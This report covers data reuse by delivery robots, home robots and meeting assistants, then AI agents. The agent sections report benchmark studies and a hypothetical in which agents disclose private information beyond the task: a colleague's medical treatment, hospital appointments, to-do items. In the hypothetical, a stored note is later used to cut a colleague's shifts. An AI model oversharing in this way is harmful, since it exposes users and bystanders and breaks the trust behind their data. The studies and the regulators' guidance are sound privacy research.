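Mitchell Breidinger ordered groceries through DoorDash in September 2025, and a Coco robot delivered them. To open it, he had to stand about a metre from its cameras and LiDAR while typing a code into his phone, and he alleges that a remote pilot was watching the live video (Tech Times UK's *Food Delivery Robots Accused of Scanning Faces and Hands* (2026)). Barry Schain received three Uber Eats orders from Serve robots, the last on 4 October 2026. TechRadar's *'Sidewalk surveillance'* reports that both men say they had not asked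 for delivery by robot.

| | Coco | Serve |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged scans | Face and hand measurements of customers, and scans of people on the pavement | The same |
| Alleged reuse | Shares robot data with OpenAI for AI training | Licenses video and LiDAR data to others, who train their own models |
| Company's answer | It has collected no biometric data in Chicago, so it has never shared any | It does not use the data to identify people, and its systems are not designed to |
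| Damages sought | $1,000 for each negligent violation, $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one | The same |

Both companies deny breaking the law, but in these answers neither denies passing on ordinary recordings. Coco's answer covers only biometric data, and Serve's covers identification. Serve had already described its licensing plans to investors. Serve Robotics' *Form 10-Q* (2026), from May, lists both the licensing business and the Illinois law among its risks.

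The cases may depend on what counts as a scan of face or hand geometry. A LiDAR sensor a metre away measures the shape of a hand even if no one wants to identify its owner. Laboratory tests show that software can identify people from LiDAR recordings of how they walk, but that does not prove that Coco or Serve kept such measurements or could identify anyone from them. In 2024 a federal appeals court in California ruled in a case against Facebook that the Illinois law does not cover face measurements that cannot identify a person. Illinois judges do not have to follow that ruling. The plaintiffs will also need evidence, held by the companies, of what the robots stored.

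If a court approved a class of 10,000 customers and they won one payment each, the damages would total $10 million to $50 million. Serve expects revenue of $9 million to $10 million for all of 2026. A victory for the customers might not help passers-by much, however. The companies could add a consent form to the delivery apps, but that would not get consent from pedestrians who encounter the robots.

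Serve's current privacy notice lists AI training among the uses of data. The notice is dated ten days after the suits, but the timing alone does not show that the lawsuits prompted the update.

### The robot-vacuum pictures

Training usually involves workers called data labellers, who draw boxes around objects in pictures and name them so that software can learn what a chair or a cable looks like. In December 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that workers in Venezuela had posted pictures taken by test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum in private groups online. The magazine obtained 15 of the pictures, taken in 2020, including one of a woman on the toilet.

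iRobot, an American company, had sent the pictures to Scale AI, which hired the labellers. It had shared more than 2 million images with that firm. iRobot stressed that these were modified development robots, that ordinary customers' vacuums did not record such pictures, and that the testers had signed agreements. It ended its contract with Scale AI. But several testers later told the magazine that they had felt misled, because they had not understood that people would look at the images.

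The testers knew that iRobot was collecting video to improve its robots, so this was not simple function creep. However, they seem to have expected a computer, not people, to process the video. A consent form should therefore state whether people will view the recordings, in which countries they work and who employs them. The supplier can also crop people out of a picture before sending it for labelling, because a labeller marking a sock on a bathroom floor does not need to see who is in the room.

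Since then, home-robot companies have sought recordings from paying customers as well as testers. In October 2024 Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported that Ecovacs trained AI on photos, videos and voice recordings from customers who joined its product-improvement programme. The company said its robots anonymised the data before uploading it. Its privacy policy allowed it to keep using recordings that customers had deleted in the app. A year later 1X, which makes a humanoid robot for the home, told buyers that remote workers might steer the robot through difficult chores and that the company needed buyers' data to improve it. Owners could approve each remote session and have people blurred.

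That is a more honest bargain than the testers got. It still leaves out the guest who comes to dinner.

### When the company fails or changes hands

A robot company's recordings and maps are also assets that somebody may buy. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy protection, with a plan to transfer the whole company to Picea, the Chinese manufacturer that built its vacuums and had become its main lender. iRobot said its app would keep working. In 2017, after an interview about sharing home maps with other technology firms alarmed customers, iRobot's founder had promised that the company would never sell their data. Transferring the whole company can technically keep such a promise, because the maps still belong to iRobot even though iRobot has a new owner.

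Under American bankruptcy law, if a company's privacy policy forbade it to pass on personal information, the information can be sold only in keeping with that policy, or after a court has heard from an independent privacy ombudsman and approved the sale. Congress added this rule in 2005, after the failed toy shop Toysmart tried to sell a customer list it had promised to keep private. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

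The rule concerns the sale of data, so a change in who owns the company may not trigger it. Its definition of personal information is based on details that people supplied when they obtained a product or service for personal use, so a customer's name, address and floor plan may qualify, but a stranger's face in a delivery robot's video probably does not. Many privacy policies already allow transfers in a sale, which leaves the ombudsman little to defend.

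In the EU, the purpose rule still binds a buyer, so it could not lawfully use a bankrupt firm's street video for whatever product it wanted. Enforcing this against a foreign buyer is harder. The surest protection is for companies to keep little that could be sold. If a delivery company that deletes its video after 72 hours went bankrupt, a buyer could get only three days of video, along with any maps and models the company had made.

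### Why deleting the video is not enough

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often millions or billions of them. Suppose the pavement robot's software learns to predict where pedestrians will walk. For each frame it makes a guess, compares the guess with what the person did next, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *η* · *g*(*w*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

Here *w*ₜ is the set of weights before the step, *x*ₜ is the frame, *g* is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step. The program no longer needs the frame after this step. If the city deletes the video the next day, the weights do not change.

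An engineer can remove one person's contribution from a simple average. If ten gaps on a pavement average 1.8 metres and someone withdraws a gap of 2.7 metres, the other nine average (18 − 2.7) / 9 = 1.7 metres. This does not work with the formula above, because the step for frame 1,000 depends on the weights that the previous 999 frames produced, so removing frame 1 would change every later step. The reliable way to remove a frame's influence is to train again without it, which can be expensive.

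Engineers can prepare for removal requests by dividing the recordings into, say, 20 parts, training a separate small model on each, and combining the models' answers. If one person's frames are all in one part, removing them means retraining a twentieth of the system. The saving shrinks as requests add up. Twenty requests spread randomly across the parts would affect about 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of them, or 13 of the 20. Small models trained on less data may also be less accurate.

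Whether this matters to a bystander depends on what the model learned. Software that has learned that people step around puddles reveals nothing about any particular person. But some models memorise parts of their training data. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in the training data of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and recovered near-copies of about 100 of them. A robot that waits outside the same café every morning would also record much the same scene many times.

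The EU's privacy regulators concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that each case needs its own assessment. They also said that the GDPR does not cover an anonymous model, even if the developer broke the law in training it. A developer could therefore train a model on video it should not have used and still be allowed to keep using the model, as long as the model is anonymous.

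### A purpose for the model itself

In *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the lawyer Hannah Ruschemeier proposed closing this gap by extending the purpose rule from the data to the model. A developer could then train, use and pass on a model only for the purposes for which the data was collected. One of their concerns is that an employer could screen job applicants with a model that researchers had trained on psychiatric patients' data to help treatment.

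Suppose the pavement robot's supplier trains a model to recognise obstacles, including tents, and licenses it to a second city that wants to clear encampments. No video leaves the first city, and nobody there is harmed. The people who lose their tents never appeared in the recordings, so they have no rights over the recordings. A limit on what the model may be used for would stop the transfer, but ordinary data protection probably would not if the model is anonymous.

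The proposal has serious problems. Developers often combine many sources, and a model trained on 50 collections could be used only for purposes that all 50 share, which may be none. General-purpose models, which answer questions and analyse pictures of every kind, have no single purpose to which they could be limited. The rule could also block welcome reuse, such as in an app that helps blind people avoid the same obstacles. Inspectors cannot tell a model's purpose from its weights, and anyone who has the weights can copy them without leaving a log entry.

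Critics could also ask why the law should care where a model came from if the real objection is to clearing encampments. The EU's AI Act takes roughly that approach, placing duties on listed high-risk uses regardless of the training data, but a harmful use may not be on the list. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's limit is easier to apply to a robot company that trained a model on its own fleet's recordings, since the company knows what it told people when it recorded them. It seems much harder to apply to a model trained on a large part of the internet.

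### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission has made several companies delete models as well as data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which had used pictures from its photo-storage app to develop face recognition that it then offered to business clients. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had built with the pictures. In 2023 the commission alleged that Ring, Amazon's doorbell and camera company, had let staff and contractors view customers' private videos and had trained algorithms on recordings without proper consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete models and anything else it had derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

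Such orders take away the benefit of breaking a promise, which a modest fine may not do. European regulators can also order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model. But the orders come years late and bind only the company that settled, so they may not recover copies that other firms already hold. They can also destroy a model that thousands of people find useful when only part of its training data was at fault, so a regulator has reason to ask first whether retraining would be enough.

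A city can limit model training in the pavement robot's contract instead of depending on a regulator. The contract can allow the supplier to train only the software that steers this robot and finds cracks, and require it to list every model trained on the city's video, with the dates of the recordings. The supplier must also keep that video separate from other customers' data so that it can retrain models without the city's video. When the contract ends, the supplier must either delete the listed models or retrain them. The supplier will probably ask for a higher price, because it can't use the video to improve its other robots. If that price is too high, the city can let the supplier keep the navigation model, which poses little risk to residents, and require it to delete any model that detects people or tents.

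## Keeping software agents to their task

A city can keep faces out of the pavement robot's recordings by aiming its camera at the ground. It is harder to limit what a software agent that books travel can see, because the invitation it needs is in a mailbox with everything else. An agent with access to that mailbox can read all of it, keep notes between tasks and pass the contents to other programs, so its use can widen even if nobody proposes a new use.

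### One trip to Lyon

Suppose Marta, who runs a city's pavement survey, asks an agent to book a train and a hotel for a conference in Lyon and to tell her manager, Paul, when she will be away. The agent can use her mailbox, her calendar and a booking site. It also has a memory, where it saves notes for later tasks.

| Step | What the task needs | What else the agent handles | What happens to the surplus |
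|---|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox for "Lyon" | The dates and the venue | A message from her colleague Tom about his treatment at a clinic there | Read |
| Check the calendar | Her free hours | The title of a hospital appointment on the day she leaves | Read |
| Look up old bookings | The kind of seat she likes | The name of the person who shared her last hotel room | Read |
| Fill in the hotel form | Name, dates, payment | "Arriving late after a hospital appointment" in the notes box | **Shared** with the hotel |
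| Email Paul | The dates of her absence | The same explanation | **Shared** with her manager |
| Save notes for next time | The kind of seat she likes | "Tom is having treatment in Lyon" | **Stored** |

A month later Marta asks the same agent to plan the summer shifts. It finds the note about Tom and gives him fewer hours. Tom wrote to Marta as a friend, and his message has now affected his work. Under the GDPR the city should have checked whether the new use was compatible with the old one, but nobody knew there was a new use. An inspector comparing the agent's permissions in May and June would find no difference.

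### How much agents disclose

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) tested whether agents that work through websites use sensitive information only when a task requires it. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude sometimes used it unnecessarily. According to *PrivacyFlow* (2026), the test put the sensitive data in the agent's instructions and counted any use of it as a leak, whoever received it.

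Newer tests consider who receives the information. They draw on "contextual integrity", the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that information should move only in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. Marta's airline may need her passport number, for example, but Paul does not.

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents 117 invented tasks in a workspace of six apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. For each task, they listed what the agent's message had to include and what it had to leave out. Twelve of the 15 agents disclosed something forbidden in more than half the tasks, and the average was 67.9%.

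An agent's task completion rate was a poor predictor of how often it leaked. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 81.2% of the tasks and leaked in 14.0% of those it attempted, while Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 96.6% and leaked in 98.3% of those it attempted.

In those runs the agents received the contents of the apps as text. Goel and Gurevych then had two Claude models operate the apps themselves. Opus 4.7 leaked information in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message or other output, and Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. In one run the user asked Opus to send Nora the remaining items on a to-do list as a status update. It sent all 12, including items involving the vet, the plumber and an outside business contact. The request was vague, and a human assistant might also have sent too much, but would probably have left out the vet.

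In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and a hotel-booking site. They tested 12 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, and repeated every task five times. The table shows six of these combinations.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, first run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
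|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Kimi K3 in OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

Claude Opus 5 appears twice, with results 11 percentage points apart, so a buyer needs test results for the whole product as well as for the model inside it.

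Both teams kept tasks that had already made other agents leak, and Guo and colleagues also reworded requests to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing. An office should therefore not expect a third of its own emails to leak. The results are more useful for comparing agents and seeing which kinds of data leak.

If every task had the same 32.5% chance of leaking in each run, Opus 5 would have leaked at least once over five runs in about 86% of the tasks (1 − 0.675⁵). The actual figure was 46%, so leaks tend to recur in the same tasks. An office can therefore learn a lot by running its ten most common tasks five times each with invented data and reading what the agent sends.

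Agents were better at protecting data that looks secret. Averaged over the 12 agents, credit-card details leaked 17.1% of the time and American social security numbers 29.4%, but booking details leaked 76.5% of the time and personal preferences 84.7%. Medical details also leaked less often than general personal information. So on the Lyon trip, an agent would probably protect the hospital appointment better than the name of the person who shared Marta's room.

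Some of these leaks are debatable. Guo and colleagues had a person check 157 of the items they had marked as private, and the reviewer agreed with 94.3% of the labels. In one disagreement, about hotels, the reviewer thought staff could give better service if they knew some of a guest's preferences.

Agents can also give information away without writing anything. *PrivacyFlow* cites a test called SPILLage, in which agents on live shopping sites overshared through clicks and navigation five times as often as through text. If Marta's agent ticks "step-free room" because of something it read in her mail, the booking site receives information about her health before she has seen a draft. *Got a Secret?* (2026) also found that agents disclosed more private information after seeing other agents do so.

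### Instructions and filters

The cheapest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Goel and Gurevych tried three written instructions on three models, which without them leaked in an average of 51.7% of the tasks they attempted:

- read only the fields that the task requires (19.0%)
- follow a four-point checklist on what is necessary and suitable for the recipient (15.8%)
- name the recipient, and what is appropriate for that person, before writing (16.2%)

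Each instruction also led the agents to complete more tasks. Naming the recipient raised the average completion rate from 63.2% to 86.3%, perhaps because it made the agent work out what the message was for. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved the most but still leaked in 29.1% of attempted tasks, down from 92.4%.

Goel and Gurevych also tried a separate model that deleted private items from each draft before it was sent. Across all tasks, including those an agent refused, this filter reduced the leak rate from 37.7% to 10.2%, slightly lower than the 12.5% to 15.4% with the instructions. But the task completion rate fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. The filter was not given the task, so it often removed information the recipient needed. A filter given the task might do better.

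*GapLeak* (2026) found that instructions to use as little data as possible only partly reduced disclosure, because the agent could still access the sensitive data. On this evidence, an office should always add such an instruction, since it takes almost no effort, but should not rely on it alone.

### What regulators expect

The British, Spanish and Turkish data-protection authorities, and the one that supervises the EU's own institutions, published papers on agents between November 2025 and March 2026, according to Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*.

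The British paper, from January 2026, sets out early thinking and is not formal guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*. The ICO's chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* warns that organisations could define an agent's purpose too broadly in order to cover everything it might do. A purpose such as "assisting staff" would cover the Lyon trip, the shift plan and nearly anything else. The ICO also rejects giving an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". It expects that more capable agents may seek out new personal data or use old data for new purposes by themselves, and holds the organisation responsible when they do.

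People the ICO consulted disagreed about how much access to give agents. Some wanted users to choose in advance what an agent could open for each purpose. Others reasonably preferred wider access because an agent works better when it knows more about its user. For example, an agent that has read a user's old bookings can avoid giving her a window seat if she dislikes them. A sensible compromise would be to give an agent more access as it proves reliable. But function creep often happens through the same kind of small steps, so somebody should approve and record each increase in access.

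In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), the Spanish regulator, the AEPD, wants organisations to limit data at each step as well as for the task as a whole. When an agent answers email, the step that checks the grammar does not need the recipient's name, and the step that sends the message does not need to analyse its content. The AEPD also recommends separating memory by purpose, case and user where necessary. For instance, a password supplied for one purpose should not be available when the agent works on another.

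In October 2026 the AEPD published ten rules for the public, *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, which tell people to grant agents access but not "blank cheques". Where the service allows it, the rules advise people to share one folder or calendar instead of the whole account, and to let the agent read data but require approval before it changes or deletes anything. The AEPD also advised against permanent authorisations, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026).

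### Meeting assistants that train on what they hear

Otter.ai, a Californian company, sells an assistant that joins online meetings and transcribes them. In February 2025 Justin Brewer joined a Zoom call where someone else was using it. He had no Otter account, according to Gizmodo's *Otter.ai Sued for Allegedly Recording Work Calls Without Consent*. That August he sued, alleging that the company recorded meetings without everyone's consent and used the recordings to train its AI. Michigan Public (2025) reported that by default the assistant does not ask participants for permission to record.

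Brewer was a bystander, like a pedestrian who passes a delivery robot. Transcripts help people who are deaf or who missed the meeting, and software trained on real meetings should cope better with accents and interruptions. Companies also have a simpler reason to train on meetings, since the easiest data to obtain is what already flows through the product, as ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) observes.

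In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed some claims in the combined case against Otter, including one over unauthorised access to computers. The judge also found that several plaintiffs had not shown a reasonable expectation of privacy, but let claims over interception, eavesdropping and the collection of voice data continue, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). The surviving claims rest on federal and Californian wiretap laws and the Illinois biometric law, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). The judge decided only that these claims may go ahead, so Otter may still win.

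None of these laws includes a direct test of whether training is compatible with taking notes. The reuse can still matter because some judges treat a recording service as the user's own tool if it works only for that user, but as an eavesdropper if it can use the conversation for its own purposes. Similar suits are under way against other companies. One accuses Fireflies.AI of recording voices without the notice and consent that Illinois requires, according to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy*. In *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg advises makers of such tools to review their default settings for training and check whether their consent process covers non-users.

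Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU, intervened before the training began. On 4 December 2026 it announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that several of these companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents or similar tools could reach, and had now promised not to. It considers such training a breach of the GDPR. It added that people who write to somebody with an agent probably don't know that the agent can read their messages, as in Tom's case. The statement does not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check whether they keep the promise.

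### Limits inside and outside the model

A limit is firmer if another program enforces it than if it depends on the agent's model retaining an instruction. Suppliers can build the same measure either way.

| Limit | On the Lyon trip | What enforces it | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for one task | The agent can open one mail folder, and can see when Marta is busy but not why, until she returns | The mail and calendar servers | Marta has to move messages into the folder |
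| Written instruction | "Use only what this booking needs" | **The model** | Some leaks remain |
| Separate memory | The shift planner cannot open the travel notes | The storage system, or **the model** if all notes share one store and the agent must ignore some | Marta has to repeat some preferences |
| Approval before data leaves | Marta sees the hotel form and the email to Paul first | The program that sends them, or **the model** if the agent chooses when to ask | People approve without reading |
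| Fixed fields | The hotel form has an arrival time but no notes box | The booking tool | The agent cannot pass on an unusual request |
| Log | A list of every message opened, note saved and form sent | The servers, or **the model** if the list is the agent's own summary | It reveals a leak only afterwards |

Limiting an agent's access to what one task needs prevents the most function creep, because the agent cannot store or share a message it never opened. If Marta's agent had seen only a travel folder, it would not have learned about Tom. But it would also miss a message about a cancelled train that arrived in the main inbox. A mail rule that copies everything from the railway and the hotel into the folder would prevent most of these misses.

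Approval works best when it is rare. If a department's agents complete 40 tasks a day and ask for approval three times per task, staff need half an hour a day to read the 120 requests at 15 seconds each. Most people will soon click without reading. The AEPD warns that accepting every permission out of tiredness is not control. The sending program could ask only when data goes to a new recipient or includes free text, and send a standard hotel form without asking.

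The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, distinguishes between switching off an agent's memory storage and instructing the agent to disregard what it has stored. After such an instruction the stored data still exists, and a later task, a software update or a court order could bring it back. A product's "forget" button may do either, so a buyer should ask which.

An agent's logs need to cover what it opened as well as what it sent. Staff can then sample them in the same way as number-plate searches. But a full log of Marta's agent would also contain Tom's message. The AEPD points out that a component serving several purposes, such as the language model, can collect everyone's data in its logs, which somebody may later use to adjust a model. It recommends that such a component record only the source and type of each request, and that the content stay in a separate log for each purpose.

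All of this applies only to agents the organisation knows about. The ICO warns that staff who experiment with short-lived agents may soon process personal data in ways nobody foresaw. A data-protection officer can ask the mail administrator for a list of every program with permission to read a mailbox and the date each permission was granted, then cancel any permission that no current task needs.

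An auditor can also test whether memory is separate. The auditor puts an invented detail, such as a colleague's pet parrot, in a message in the travel folder and has the agent book a trip. A week later, the auditor gives the shift planner a task where the parrot would be relevant. If the shift planner mentions the parrot, the separation has failed. If it doesn't, it may still have stored the detail, so the auditor should also search its notes for the word "parrot".
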